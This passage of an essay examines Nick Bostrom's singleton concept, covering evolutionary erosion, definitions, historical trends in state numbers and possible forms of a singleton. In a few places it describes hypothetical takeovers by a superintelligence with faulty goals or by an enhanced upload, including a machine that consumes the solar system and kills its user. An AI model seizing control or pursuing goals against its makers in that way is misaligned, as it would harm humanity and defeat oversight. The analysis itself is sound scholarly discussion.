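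His verdict on this outcome became harsher. In the 2002 outline, a mere loss of share "may or may not" count as an existential disaster, depending on the details. In the full version he wrote that even if the eudaemonic agents escaped extinction, the result "would still be a disaster" because of the lost opportunity. The earlier wording seems better. A eudaemonic civilisation with a few galaxies would have lost most of what it could have had, but it would still be far larger and richer than anything that has existed so far. Someone who cares more about the good things that exist than about those that might have existed could accept this outcome calmly.

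### Why prevention would not be enough

If erosion is the default, people could try to prevent it by ensuring that no fitness-maximizers ever arise. Bostrom thought this would be feasible where the threat came from simple copying errors. Uploads could check each copy against the original before running it. Engineers could encrypt the control systems of tiny self-copying machines, so that any random change would break the machine instead of altering it. Biological humans could screen embryos for unwanted mutations or use cloning.

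New types could also arise without copying errors. Uploads that exchange modules could produce combinations nobody had predicted. Someone could become ruthless by growing up, enhancing their mind or picking up a new idea. To rule all this out, a society would have to forbid experiments, self-improvement and social change. Bostrom called such a society a "fossilized world" and thought it undesirable in itself.

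Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would become maximizers if they could. They would upload, make as many copies of themselves as possible and give up leisure to get ahead. In the SL4 discussion, for example, list member Sebastian Hagen wrote that he might choose a life of all work and no fun almost as soon as he became an upload. A society could not get rid of such people in any acceptable way, and Bostrom did not want it to. He thought prevention could help in particular cases, and mentioned laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values, but he did not think it could solve the whole problem.

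### Changing which types succeed

The alternative is to let the maximizers exist but change the fitness function so that eudaemonic agents can still flourish. Bostrom rejected the description of this policy as helping the weak, because society already helps decide which types count as strong. Greater fitness also does not make a type more deserving. If a plague killed every mammal, the germ would have proved fitter, but the outcome would not be good.

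Bostrom described the aim as maximizing the total resources that eudaemonic agents possess, or at least keeping that total from reaching zero. He did not want to make the whole world favour them, since many other agents would be harmless or useful, as animals are to people now. Suppose that eudaemonic agents own everything in an economy worth 100. If unconscious robots enter it, raise its total to 300 and end up with 60% of it, the eudaemonic agents still have 120. By Bostrom's measure they have gained, although the robots now own more.

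Banning outsourcing would protect eudaemonic minds but would waste the real gains from specialists. Bostrom preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds, which would still let people outsource where the benefit was greatest. In the numerical example, a 10% tax on the maximizers' growth lowers it from 5% to 4.5%. This removes the gap in growth rates, so the maximizers' share stays at 1% indefinitely.

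Bostrom gave three reasons for doubting that a free market would be enough without the tax. An economist might think it would be, because people who value a eudaemonic life can pay for one, just as they now divide their income between holidays and savings without a government telling them how.

Property rights may fail, because maximizers that became very powerful could seize the eudaemonic agents' property, or take it quietly by getting governments to pass favourable laws. The eudaemonic agents might steal too, but Bostrom expected them to lose more than they gained because they would be less productive. Even perfect enforcement would not protect territory that nobody owned yet, which includes almost all of space.

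Values may also drift. The eudaemonic agents would have to live forever without changing their minds, or pass their values on to nearly all their descendants. If some of them became maximizers, an equal number would have to come back. In the same example, if eudaemonic agents holding one thousandth of the group's resources convert in each period and none return, the 10% tax is no longer enough, and it takes a tax above about 12% to keep the converts from gaining an ever larger share. Bostrom suggested that people could use "safety pacts" to reduce drift. Before altering your mind, you would give friends you trusted, or a copy of yourself, the authority to undo the change if they thought your earlier self would have objected.

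His remaining reason is that the survival of eudaemonic agents may be a public good, and so open to free riding. A million people might all want such agents to exist in the distant future and still let them die out, although all of them would have preferred to pay into what Bostrom called a "eudaemonics conservation fund". The agents' survival is a public good in this sense only if people care about a distant future they won't see.

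These are ordinary arguments for government, and an existing state could act on all of them within its borders. They don't yet show that everyone needs to be under a single authority.

### The detour through war

Before he took that step, Bostrom considered what would happen if property rights broke down completely and the agents fought over resources. Among plants or animals, the less efficient type would die out, but he didn't think this was certain for intelligent agents, because they can make alliances. There is no reason why eudaemonic agents should all be on one side and maximizers on the other.

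Advanced agents might also be able to make binding commitments. If others could scan a mind and verify its motives, and if technology could fix those motives for good, an ally could prove that it would never betray the alliance. When war broke out, the growing coalitions would bid for agents who had not yet joined, and some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the side that went on to win. Since the winners could not go back on the deal, these survivors would be safe forever.

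This gives eudaemonic agents a little hope even without a plan. It works only if they have something to offer while the coalitions are still forming, and only for those who join the winning one. It also assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone, which Bostrom admitted was a large assumption. Even a war that ended well would use up lives, wealth and a great deal of time.

He argued instead that the alliance at the end of the story would be a kind of singleton, because it could enforce basic laws on all its members and would have no rivals. If the best outcome of the war is a singleton, he reasoned, people would do better to set one up without the war. This is persuasive if the only choice is between reaching that arrangement peacefully or violently. But the alliance is stable because of binding commitments, and agents who could make those might use them to prevent the war while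 staying independent in everything else.

### Selection one level up

The case for a singleton depends on the claim that no smaller authority could keep evolution under control. Bostrom argued that a country could control evolution within its borders, but that this would usually lower its total output. Countries that aimed only at output would then pull ahead, and "evolutionary selection would simply reemerge at a higher level". The country that controlled evolution would have to give up its policy or be marginalized. It might give up the policy early, because its leaders could foresee this.

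Suppose that a large region holds 99% of the world's resources and imposes the 10% tax, so that everyone in it grows at 4.5%. A small neighbour made up of maximizers holds the other 1%, has no tax and grows at 5%. It reaches parity with the region after about 963 periods, exactly when untaxed maximizers would have reached parity inside the region. The tax stops maximizers from gaining ground within the region, but it does not delay parity.

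The logic is sound, but it needs several assumptions. One is that a eudaemonic life slows growth. If rested and playful minds have better ideas, there may be no growth gap to tax away, and Bostrom noted in 2002 that play presumably evolved because it was useful. The neighbour must also be able to harm the region. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, the region can keep what it has and loses only what the neighbour claims first. Bostrom questioned whether eudaemonic agents could hold out this way, but he did not argue the point in detail.

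The region, which starts out ninety-nine times as rich as its neighbour, could also use that advantage to make the neighbour adopt the tax, or the two could sign a treaty. Bostrom would probably say that such an arrangement, if it were stable enough to last, amounts to a singleton, because he counted a stable alliance of leading powers as one. This makes his conclusion easier to defend but more modest. It excludes a world of independent countries in which each protects its own eudaemonic citizens, but it doesn't require a world government.

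A narrow treaty is a harder case. Countries could agree on one tax and inspect one another but remain independent in everything else, so they would not be a single decision-making power. Bostrom could object that one cheat is enough to start the process again. In the example, though, a cheat with 1% of all resources needs 963 periods to catch up, and the others have that long to notice and react. That is plenty of time if a period is a year, but if it is an hour, they may not be able to agree on a response in time. How much coordination would be needed under this argument therefore depends mostly on how fast the competitors grow compared with how fast governments can act.

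On the argument's assumptions, a singleton is necessary to avoid the problem but not sufficient. Wilson, the SL4 member who replied to Medina, pointed out that competition would continue even under a "Sysop", a machine that stopped its subjects from harming one another, unless something kept the conscious minds apart from the others. Bostrom agreed that the absence of rivals was not enough. The singleton would have to regulate its own population so that nothing could grow up inside it and overturn its constitution. It would also have to care about eudaemonic agents, since a singleton devoted to output could produce the all-work world on purpose.

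### Laws over cosmic distances

A singleton that spread through space would have trouble enforcing its laws. A colony thousands of light years away could break them long before anyone at home heard of it, and Hanson had already argued that catching colonists who slip ahead would be extremely expensive. Bostrom addressed this in a footnote, calling it "at root a technical problem".

His solution was to send out only colonists who had a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One law would require them to give the same desire to all their descendants. Another would require them to check their descendants more strictly as technology improved, so that the probability of defection would approach zero. The singleton could also put off settling distant space until it had the technology to do this safely. Waiting does require a singleton, because a divided world could not stop an impatient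 power from leaving first.

A probability of defection that approaches zero is not quite enough, because there would be so many generations in which someone could defect. Suppose the chance of a defection is 1/2 in the first generation of colonies, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The chance that nobody has defected after N generations is then 1/(N + 1), which is 1% after ninety-nine generations. If the chances are instead the squares of these numbers, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance that nobody has defected never falls below one half. The checks therefore have to improve fast enough, and faster still if each generation founds more colonies than the last.

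The footnote is also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's discussion of prevention, where he argued that learning, growth and enhancement could turn agents into fitness-maximizers in ways nobody could predict. The footnote assumes that agents would keep one desire intact for millions of years while they learned and enhanced themselves on distant worlds. He could answer that a single desire to obey certain laws is easier to preserve than a whole eudaemonic character, and that may be right. But if engineers could make a desire that durable, eudaemonic agents could use the same technique to keep their own values from drifting, which would greatly weaken one of his three objections to the free market.

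### What Bostrom did not claim

Bostrom wrote that his paper "will not claim that this is what will happen", and he saw no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution's default course is bad. He wanted to replace the optimists' confidence with agnosticism. His main claim was that if evolution leads to erosion by default, only a singleton can prevent it.

Bostrom came to state more firmly that only a singleton could control evolution. In the 2002 outline, he wrote that a singleton "may be" the only way. In the revised text, he called controlling evolution "a feat that could only be accomplished by a singleton". The arguments he added in between, about markets and war, support directing evolution more than they support the claim that only a singleton could do it, which rests on much the same reasoning in both texts.

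Bostrom also did not recommend building a singleton now. He wrote that even if one turned out to be necessary, which policies made sense in the present would be a separate question. A singleton would reduce some risks and might increase others, above all the risk that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. This is a real drawback, because the stability that lets a good singleton protect what people value from erosion would also keep a bad one in power.

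In the 2002 paper, Bostrom warned that the process might be impossible to stop once it had begun, which would make the advice to wait harder to follow. People might be able to avoid a whimper only by preventing the chain of events from starting. He called the danger a "weighty concern" for long-term strategy and thought that near-term choices could decide the matter. He also wrote that it might call for a coordinated global strategy even more than nuclear weapons did. The important date for his argument is therefore when fast-copying minds first appear, but he did not say how much coordination would be needed by then.

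## 2005–2006: the published definition and the case for and against

How much coordination the erosion argument requires depends on what counts as a singleton. Until 2005 Bostrom had defined the word only in emails and briefly in papers on other subjects. *What is a Singleton?*, his seven-page note from that year, defines the term, gives examples, describes a singleton's advantages and disadvantages, and makes a prediction.

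### The definition and its two powers

In the published definition, Bostrom's "single decision-making agency at the highest level" can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

Bostrom didn't explain why he chose taxation and territory as examples, but they fit his other arguments closely. A tax was his preferred way of protecting eudaemonic agents from fitness-maximizers, and whoever allocates territory can stop colonists from racing one another to settle space.

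The wording had changed several times since 1998. The world dictator who fears a coup, an awkward case for the first definition, is a good test of what the changes did:

| Year | Wording | Does the nervous dictator count? |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | A power without "external competition" | Unclear: the plotters aren't external, but they limit what he can do |
| 2002 | "Only one independent agent" at the highest level | Probably, since the plotters are below that level |
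| 2004 | "Only one independent decision-making power" at the highest level | Probably, though his regime isn't stable |
| 2005 | "A single decision-making agency" that can prevent internal threats | No |

In the 2004 chapter, Bostrom treated freedom from internal challenges as something a singleton needs to be sure of lasting. In 2005 he listed it among the powers a singleton has. The power over taxes and territory also excludes a world emperor who has no foreign rivals but whose barons keep all the revenue. That emperor might have qualified under the September 1998 definition. Wasteful regimes, which the November 1998 efficiency test excluded, can qualify again under the 2005 definition.

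The definition also changed from calling a singleton a power or an agent to calling it a "world order", which includes the people living under it. This fits better with Bostrom's earlier point that a singleton can contain many independent minds. But he did not keep to the new wording, and a few lines later he described a machine as a singleton.

No government has ever been able to prevent "any" threat, if the word is taken literally. The literal reading also fits poorly with Bostrom's later remark that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" once formed, since a regime that can defeat every threat should fall only through neglect or by choice. Bostrom probably meant the threats that exist at a given time. On that reading, a singleton could lose this ability centuries later and would then stop being a singleton.

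It is also unclear whether the two powers are part of the definition. Bostrom introduced them with "among its powers would be", but then named the ability to solve global coordination problems as the essential property of all singletons. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on whether competition will decide how the world develops, the researcher Guive Assadi mentions the United States between 1781 and 1789, when Congress could make war and treaties but couldn't levy taxes. Assadi is unsure whether to call it one state or many. A worldwide confederation like this might prevent arms races, and so have some ability to solve global coordination problems, without any control over taxation. Whether it is a singleton depends on which part of Bostrom's note one takes as the definition.

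Bostrom wanted a concept this broad because he thought species that can solve such problems might develop very differently in the long run from species that can't. If so, the ability deserves its own name, whatever kind of agency has it.

### Neighbours in space

Bostrom added that several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another, but that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations "within reach of Earth". Presumably he thought an untaxed colony on Mars could outcompete Earth, just as an untaxed neighbour could outcompete a single country that tried to control its own evolution.

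The rule has odd consequences. A world government that granted independence to a small colony on Mars would stop being a singleton, although nothing on Earth had changed. Nobody could be certain of living under a singleton, because there might be undetected aliens in range. Bostrom also used two tests that can give different results. A civilisation a thousand light years away is in causal contact with Earth, since a radio signal could get there and back, but it may be beyond the reach of any ship.

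Even a true singleton might not end competition for good. Assadi credits a colleague, Lukas Finnveden, with the point that competition returns every time civilisations from two planets meet.

### Four problems a singleton could solve

Bostrom wrote that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral", and repeated this in the journal abstract. His case in favour covers only the good ones. He listed four problems that they could solve but that "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent powers at the top.

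Bostrom had discussed two of them in earlier work: the race to colonise space, for which he relied on Hanson's model, and evolution in a direction nobody wants. He wrote only a few lines on the second and referred readers to his longer paper. He had also discussed the danger of arms races before, but here he added that they are costly even if they never lead to war. In 2002 he had observed that foresight does not protect against them, because people predicted the US–Soviet nuclear arms race and it happened anyway.

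The remaining problem is extreme inequality. A state, an elite or one person might get a decisive technological advantage, for example through superintelligence, and use it to harm everybody else or take enormous amounts of resources. Bostrom conceded that the winner might then form a singleton, but argued that one set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. He was therefore comparing an early, broad singleton with a late, narrow one, and his argument gives no reason to want either if nobody will ever get that far ahead.

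An example with invented numbers shows why timing matters. Suppose ten states are racing for a technology that will give the winner all 100 units of resources, and each state values resources by their square root, so the first few units matter most. A guaranteed tenth is worth √10, or about 3.2, to each state. A one-in-ten chance of winning everything is worth only 0.1 × √100 = 1, so all ten gain by agreeing to share. But a state that puts its own chance at 60% values the race at 6, and would give it up only for a guaranteed 36 units. Any state that rates its chance above about 32% would rather race than accept an equal share. Agreement is therefore easiest before anyone has a lead, which is also when people are least likely to believe the technology is coming.

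All four problems call for a singleton only if independent powers can't solve them, and Bostrom hedged with "may". The political economist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people managed shared resources without a ruler. Assadi retells one about the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who were in danger of overfishing in the 1970s. They limited licences, divided the water into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one place a day, and the fishers monitored the system themselves. States did something similar when they restricted the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

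Arms races are harder to control. A fisher who finds another boat in his place knows at once who is cheating, and one extra net doesn't ruin the village. A weapons laboratory is easier to hide, and with self-copying machines a single breach might be disastrous. Assadi suggests that technology could help here too. If a state could prove how strong its forces were without revealing secrets useful to an enemy, rivals might reach bargains that are impossible now. That would reduce the need for a singleton, although nobody knows whether it will be feasible.

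### All the eggs in one basket

Bostrom wrote that the main risk of creating a singleton is that it might turn out to be a bad one. States can go bad too, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad".

A divided world has ways of limiting the damage done by a bad government. Rivals may overtake or invade a state with a ruinous economic system, and its people may emigrate. Inventions may reach it from elsewhere, and the example of more successful neighbours may inspire reform or revolution. Most of these pressures acted on East Germany in 1989, when tens of thousands of its citizens left through Hungary and Czechoslovakia and those who stayed could see on West German television how people lived across the border. People under a bad singleton would have no outside state to flee to or compare with their own.

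This is awkward for the erosion argument, because the competition that rescues people here is what a singleton is supposed to end. Bostrom counts it as a loss when a country that taxes fitness-maximizers falls behind and has to give up the tax, but as a benefit when a country with a ruinous economy falls behind and has to reform. In both cases competition removes something that was slowing growth. To justify ending competition, somebody would have to show that in the long run it will remove more good things than bad ones, and Bostrom didn't attempt the comparison.

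Bostrom did suggest that a good singleton could contain a variety of societies, so people would still have places to move to and examples to copy. But if the singleton went bad, it could easily use its power over internal threats to close down any region that embarrassed it.

Bostrom's 2002 list of existential disasters already included governments of this kind under two headings, "crunches" and "shrieks." One crunch begins with a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt. He compared it to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. One shriek is a repressive world government, which might be created by a few people who controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. The other shrieks he named were takeovers by one egoistical upload and by a superintelligence with faulty goals.

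Under the 2005 definition, all of these regimes would be singletons if they were as secure as Bostrom imagined. He thought crunches much less probable than sudden extinction, but he gave the shrieks "substantial probability". So a singleton was his main remedy for one kind of existential disaster, and every example he had named of another kind, the shriek, would also be a singleton.

Some singletons would also add layers of bureaucracy. Bostrom wrote that whether this would outweigh the benefits of coordination depends on the type of singleton and on how bad the problems are. He warned against assuming that every singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and inclined to micromanage, as large human bureaucracies often are.

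Political philosophers have other worries about world government, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *World Government*. Some fear that it would be strong enough to wipe out distinct cultures. Others fear that it would be weak, because its laws would lose their force so far from the people they governed, or that it would collapse into endless civil war. Bostrom's definition excludes these weak governments. A government whose laws nobody obeys doesn't control the major features of its domain, and one fighting a civil war has failed to prevent an internal threat. But the same fears are then reasons to doubt that any human government of the whole world could become a singleton.

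The last danger on Bostrom's list is that one nation or group might try to create a singleton by force while others are still strong enough to fight back. He added that trying to prevent a singleton could also be dangerous. In 2002 he had accepted force for a narrower purpose, against a state that refused to regulate nanotechnology. Even then he wanted the attackers to do no more than necessary, and he thought they might owe compensation to the people of the country they attacked. The two positions are consistent, but the difference between them is small. A coalition that can make every state on Earth accept inspections is already close to being able to prevent threats to its own supremacy, even if it never planned to do so.

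### The prediction

The singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called it an open question but thought it "more likely true than not". In 1998 he had predicted a permanent singleton in the non-distant future. The 2005 version doesn't require the singleton to be permanent or to form soon, so one that formed in the year 9000 and lasted a century would make it true.

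Given unlimited time, "eventually" makes a great many things likely. If there were a 1% chance of a singleton in every century, the odds would pass one half after sixty-nine centuries. But humanity might die out before then, or scatter into independent colonies that nobody can reunite. If s is the chance per century that a singleton forms, c is the chance per century that something rules it out for good, and both are small and constant, then

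P(a singleton forms) ≈ s / (s + c)

which is more than one half only if s is larger than c. On these assumptions Bostrom was betting that a singleton is more likely to come first than extinction or permanent dispersal. He gave no numbers for this. In 2002 Bostrom had written that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, though some of the disasters he had in mind would themselves be singletons.

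His first reason was historical. People once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they now also have regional alliances and international institutions. If this trend continues, the result is a singleton. He cited *Nonzero* (1999), in which the journalist Robert Wright argues that societies grow larger and more complex as people find more ways to deal with each other that benefit both sides. In a grant proposal, the ecologist Peter Turchin (2005) also expected the long expansion of states to end, "probably eventually", in a single world state.

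This argument is surprising coming from Bostrom, who had warned in his 2004 chapter that past progress may have depended on conditions that won't last. The history of states is a good place to look for such conditions.

### Counting states

In 1997 the political scientist Rein Taagepera tested the trend by measuring the areas of states over five thousand years, using the coloured patches in historical atlases. A plain count would give Monaco the same weight as China, so Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used an "effective number" of states:

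N = A² / (A₁² + A₂² + A₃² + …)

Here A is the total land area, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the areas of the individual states. If four states hold 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land, N is 3, which means the land is about as concentrated as it would be if three states held equal shares.

By this measure there were close to a million separate political units five thousand years ago. After about 600 BC, when the Persians used relay stations and provincial governors to rule at a distance, the number never again rose above 1,300. Since 1800 it has stayed below 30. In 1925, with the British empire at its largest, it was 9. The curve that fits best is

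N = 1300 × e^(−0.0019t)

where t is the year AD. It halves about every 365 years and reaches 1 around the year 3800. Taagepera thought it highly unlikely that a world state would appear, even briefly, before about 2600.

So Bostrom was right about the direction if states are measured by land area, but there has been little movement towards unity by population in the past nineteen centuries. The effective number of states by population had already fallen to about 5 by the year 100, when China held a large share of humanity. Taagepera found no lasting decline after that, and in 1995 the number was 15.

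Later estimates have mostly put the end of the trend further in the future. Taagepera reports that in 1967 Raoul Naroll gave even odds of a world state by 2200, partly because he assumed there would always be a state as large as the Soviet Union. In 1978 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro projected a single political unit by about 2300. He also estimated that the number of units rose as the population grew, from under 200,000 around 9000 BC to 600,000 around 1000 BC, and has declined only in the three thousand years since.

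Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) give the newest projection in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*. They project a single world state by about 4600, but warn that "projections are not predictions". In another chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, they extrapolate from the largest state's share of the world and get 4400 by area and 5300 by population.

Concentration fell in the twentieth century, against the long-run trend. Taagepera's effective number by area rose from 9 in 1925 to 19 in 1990, and then to 24 when the Soviet Union broke up. This is less of a problem for the trend than it looks, because his curve gives about 34 for 1925 and 29 for 1995. The world was exceptionally concentrated in 1925, and in 1995 it was still a little more concentrated than the trend would suggest.

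The simple count of states rose too. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, although some of the later members were already independent in 1945. The longer trend depends on who is counting. A commonly used register lists only 23 states in 1820, because a country needed diplomats of a certain rank from both Britain and France to qualify. The political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths count about 219 for that year, according to the *Asian Review of Books*' review of their 2025 book, *Before Colonization*. They require at least 10,000 people, control over much of the territory and over foreign relations, and recognition by other states, according to Our World in Data's *Sovereign state*.

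On the old register, the number of states has risen about eightfold since 1820. On the new one, it fell through colonial conquest until around the First World War and has since risen back to between 193 and 196, a little below where it started. Neither pattern looks like a steady decline towards a single state.

Conditions have also changed since the great empires formed. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, reviewing the 2024 book, wished it had discussed the norm against taking territory by force that took hold after 1945. He wrote that, a few mergers aside, big countries have added little territory in the decades since, and he thought that more of them would probably break up than expand greatly. Taagepera had noticed that record-breaking empires often grew by absorbing land where hardly anyone lived, such as the Mongol steppe, the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra, and that states have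 now claimed nearly all such land. Any future record therefore has to come from conquest or voluntary union.

Bostrom could fairly reply that counting states misses the regional alliances and international bodies on his list. The European Union, for example, makes its twenty-seven member countries more coordinated without changing the number of states. But those bodies have little of what his definition requires. Assadi gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can withhold help with nuclear power from countries it finds to be developing nuclear weapons, but cannot use force against them.

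The final step may also differ from the earlier ones. Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that all history is a history of competing entities. The choice of curve matters too. Taagepera had earlier fitted the size of the largest state with a curve that flattens as it approaches the total land area, and from this he expected no stable, nearly worldwide empire within a thousand years.

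The historical record does not support the idea of a permanent singleton. Taagepera found that the median large state spent about 130 years at more than half its peak size, and that this hadn't changed in five thousand years. But Bostrom hoped, or feared, that future surveillance, mind control and other security technology could make a singleton permanently stable, and none of those states had such technology.

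### Faster routes

If a world state is two thousand years away or more, people may well have founded independent colonies in space by then, and under Bostrom's rule a united Earth would no longer count as a singleton. The slow trend is therefore weak support for the hypothesis. The other causes he cites could produce a singleton much sooner.

Bostrom thought that better surveillance, lie detection, communications and artificial intelligence might make a singleton easier to create. Wider use of cryptography might make it harder to create one, at least one that relies on strong central control. He also thought that a singleton could follow from a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology, if one agency gained a decisive lead and used it to stop others from catching up.

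Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar jump today could take a country the size of the United States or China from 15% to perhaps 95%. But rivals might copy the technology and speed up at almost the same time, in which case the balance of power would hardly change. Even a huge economic lead might not be enough to create a singleton. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth of the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. How large a lead is needed depends on whether the new technology favours attack or defence, which Bostrom did not discuss in the note.

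The remaining route is political. Support for a singleton might grow as people came to see the coordination problems as urgent, and a catastrophe could speed this up. As evidence, Bostrom noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations were both created in the aftermath of world wars. He allowed that "enlightened resistance" might prevent a singleton if its disadvantages turned out to outweigh its advantages.

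After Hiroshima the reaction he had in mind did happen. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, prominent Americans called for an immediate world state because they believed nothing else could prevent a third world war. As late as 1950 *Reader's Digest* was serialising a book by the campaigner Emery Reves, and a Senate subcommittee was considering motions in favour of world federalism. The campaign then faded without producing a world state. Meanwhile the Second World War had weakened the European empires, and over the next few decades their colonies became dozens of new states.

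## The forms a singleton was said to allow

Nobody has ever lived under a singleton, so Bostrom explained the word largely through examples. In his 2004 chapter, he listed a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a benevolent and overwhelmingly powerful machine, and a widely shared moral code. In his 2005 note, he left out the alliance without explaining why, and added an uploaded mind that takes over the world and a convergence of all advanced cultures on the same values.

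To be a singleton, each of these seven forms should have the two powers in Bostrom's definition, one over threats to its supremacy and the other over matters such as taxation and territory. The governments and machines mostly have both. It is less clear that shared values and moral codes do, although they do the most to make the concept "much broader and more abstract" than world government, as Bostrom described it.

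### Governments

A democratic world republic would probably begin with a treaty in which states agreed to hand over some of their powers. Its inhabitants or their elected representatives could then decide its goals. It would have no special difficulty with taxation and territory, since governments already deal with both.

Threats are harder for a democracy to handle, because some come from voters. Suppose a region of the republic votes to secede. If the republic lets it go, Earth has two independent powers and no longer has a singleton. If the republic sends troops, it keeps its supremacy by overruling an election. Existing democracies have differed on secession. The US Supreme Court held in 1869 that no state could leave the union on its own, while the British government let Scotland vote on independence in 2014 and promised to respect the result.

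A world republic that followed the British example could satisfy Bostrom's definition, which requires only the ability to prevent threats. A state that could stop a secession but chooses not to still has that ability. But the republic would remain a singleton only as long as its citizens supported the arrangement. Many democrats would see that as an advantage, though it is less reassuring if the singleton is meant to control evolution for millions of years.

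Elections don't threaten a republic's existence, because the agency is the state, not the party in office. In a dictatorship it is less clear what the agency is. If it is the dictator, every rival threatens the singleton, which ends when he dies. If it is the regime, the singleton can outlive him. Three of Rome's four emperors in AD 69 died violently that year, but the empire survived. A world dictatorship therefore fits the definition more easily if the regime counts as the agency. Such a dictatorship could arise through conquest, a technological lead, or a coup in a world republic that had already built the police force and tax offices.

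An alliance of leading powers might form at the end of a war, as Bostrom imagined, or among states trying to avoid one. It would decide by bargaining. Smaller countries would not have to belong, as long as they were too weak to interfere. Spain and Portugal tried something like this in 1494 with the Treaty of Tordesillas, which drew a line through the Atlantic and gave Spain the newly found lands to the west and Portugal those to the east. The treaty allocated much of the world's territory, but the French, English and Dutch later settled there without regard to it.

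An alliance strong enough to deal with outsiders could still face threats from its own members. It can't act against a member if each has a veto, and it can't prevent a threat from inside if each can leave. In either case, it would be several agencies at the top that happen to agree, which the definition excludes.

Bostrom's "stable" alliance relied on permanent commitments that governments run by ordinary politicians can't make. Ordinary states could get closer by giving up their vetoes and pooling their armies and taxes, but they would then have formed a federal government. That might be why the alliance is missing from the 2005 list, though this is a guess.

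### Machines and uploads

The superintelligent machine is the simplest form. It would gain control through a lead in artificial intelligence and make decisions according to the goals its makers had given it, deliberately or by mistake. It would have no voters, heirs or allies who might leave.

Bostrom called the machine "benevolent" in one list and "friendly" in the other, but his definition requires neither. In 2002 he imagined people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom listed this as a "bang", a sudden extinction, but the calculator would still have both powers in the definition. With nobody left, it would face no threats and no global coordination problems would remain, and it would control all the territory within reach.

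At the other extreme, Bostrom described a machine that would be almost undetectable from day to day and would only enforce certain background conditions, such as security. People living under it might think they were in an ordinary world of rival countries, and might wonder why their wars never got beyond a certain size. The machine would not have to collect taxes, because the definition requires only that a singleton be able to. Bostrom added that it might use evolutionary algorithms, which produce new designs through repeated variation and selection, to make its population more diverse if that served its goals. It would have to be careful that this process did not produce something that replaced it.

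If parts of the machine were in different star systems, messages between them would take years to arrive, so each part would have to settle most matters alone. The parts would act as one agency only if they shared values, so that each chose what the others would have chosen in its place.

Bostrom's "transcending upload" is an upload that is enhanced until it is superintelligent and might then take over the world. Its goals would be those of a particular person, or what remained of them after the enhancement. It would lack some of a dictator's usual weaknesses because it would not age, could keep backups, and could fill its government with copies of itself instead of ministers who might plot.

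But the copies might also plot to take power. If Ada wants world peace, her copies share that goal, but if she wants to rule the world, each copy wants to rule it herself and has a rival who knows all her methods. An ambitious upload would first have to alter its copies so that they wanted the original to be in charge.

### Shared values

Bostrom suggested that values might converge, so that all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept "fundamentally the same values or goals". This was his 1997 convergence hypothesis without the seizure of power, so no one would have to conquer others or sign an agreement. Each culture would still make its own decisions, which would be compatible because they served the same ends. According to Bostrom, the values and everyone who embraced them would together be the singleton's decision-making agency.

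Whether convergence helps depends on what it means to have the same values. Immanuel Kant retold a joke that the French king Francis I agreed perfectly with his rival, the emperor Charles V, because both wanted Milan. Similarly, if everybody valued their own survival above all else, they would share a value but might always be at war. Convergence helps only if everybody wants the same state of the world, regardless of who brings it about or who owns what in it.

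If all cultures came to share the same goals, free riding would disappear, because each culture would value the others' resources as much as its own. Nobody would need to levy a tax, since all the money would already be going to the same ends. It would hardly matter who held which territory.

Convergence would also work at any distance, unlike any government. Bostrom's idea of sending out only colonists with a built-in desire to obey the singleton's laws amounts to engineering convergence.

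Cultures that agree about ends would still need to coordinate. Two that wanted the same star settled might both send fleets when one would have been enough. They might build weapons against each other because neither could be sure that the other had really converged. If a dissenter appeared, everyone would want him stopped, but they would still have to decide who would do it and by what means. A converged world might therefore have the control over taxation and territory that Bostrom required, in the odd sense that nobody would want to use it. But its power to deal with threats would depend on arrangements that shared values don't supply by themselves.

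### A self-enforcing moral code

The moral code is the most unusual form on either list. In the 2004 chapter it is a widely diffused code with "provisions for ensuring its own stability and enforcement". In the 2005 note, Bostrom explains how it could spread. The code might tell its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. If enough people followed it and could check on one another well enough, outsiders would gain by joining, and eventually everybody might join.

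For this idea Bostrom cited *Moral Vision*, an unpublished 2000 essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who was a research fellow at University College London until August 2000 (*Curriculum Vitæ*, 2025). Miller's *all publications by topic* lists the full title as "Moral vision: Effective altruism and ethical investment through augmented reality". The subtitle may have been added later, since the effective altruism movement took that name only in 2011.

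Miller wrote it for *The Economist*'s essay competition on the world in 2050, which Bostrom also entered. In August 2000, Bostrom told the Extropians list that his essay was a dialogue, which was "probably not what they had in mind". His *The World in 2050* (2000) is written as a virtual-reality broadcast and describes a society shaped by the need to keep nanotechnology out of irresponsible hands.

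Augmented reality lays computer-generated information over what a person sees, so Miller's title suggests a way of showing people the moral record of whoever or whatever is in front of them. A self-enforcing code would need that kind of information. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how much.

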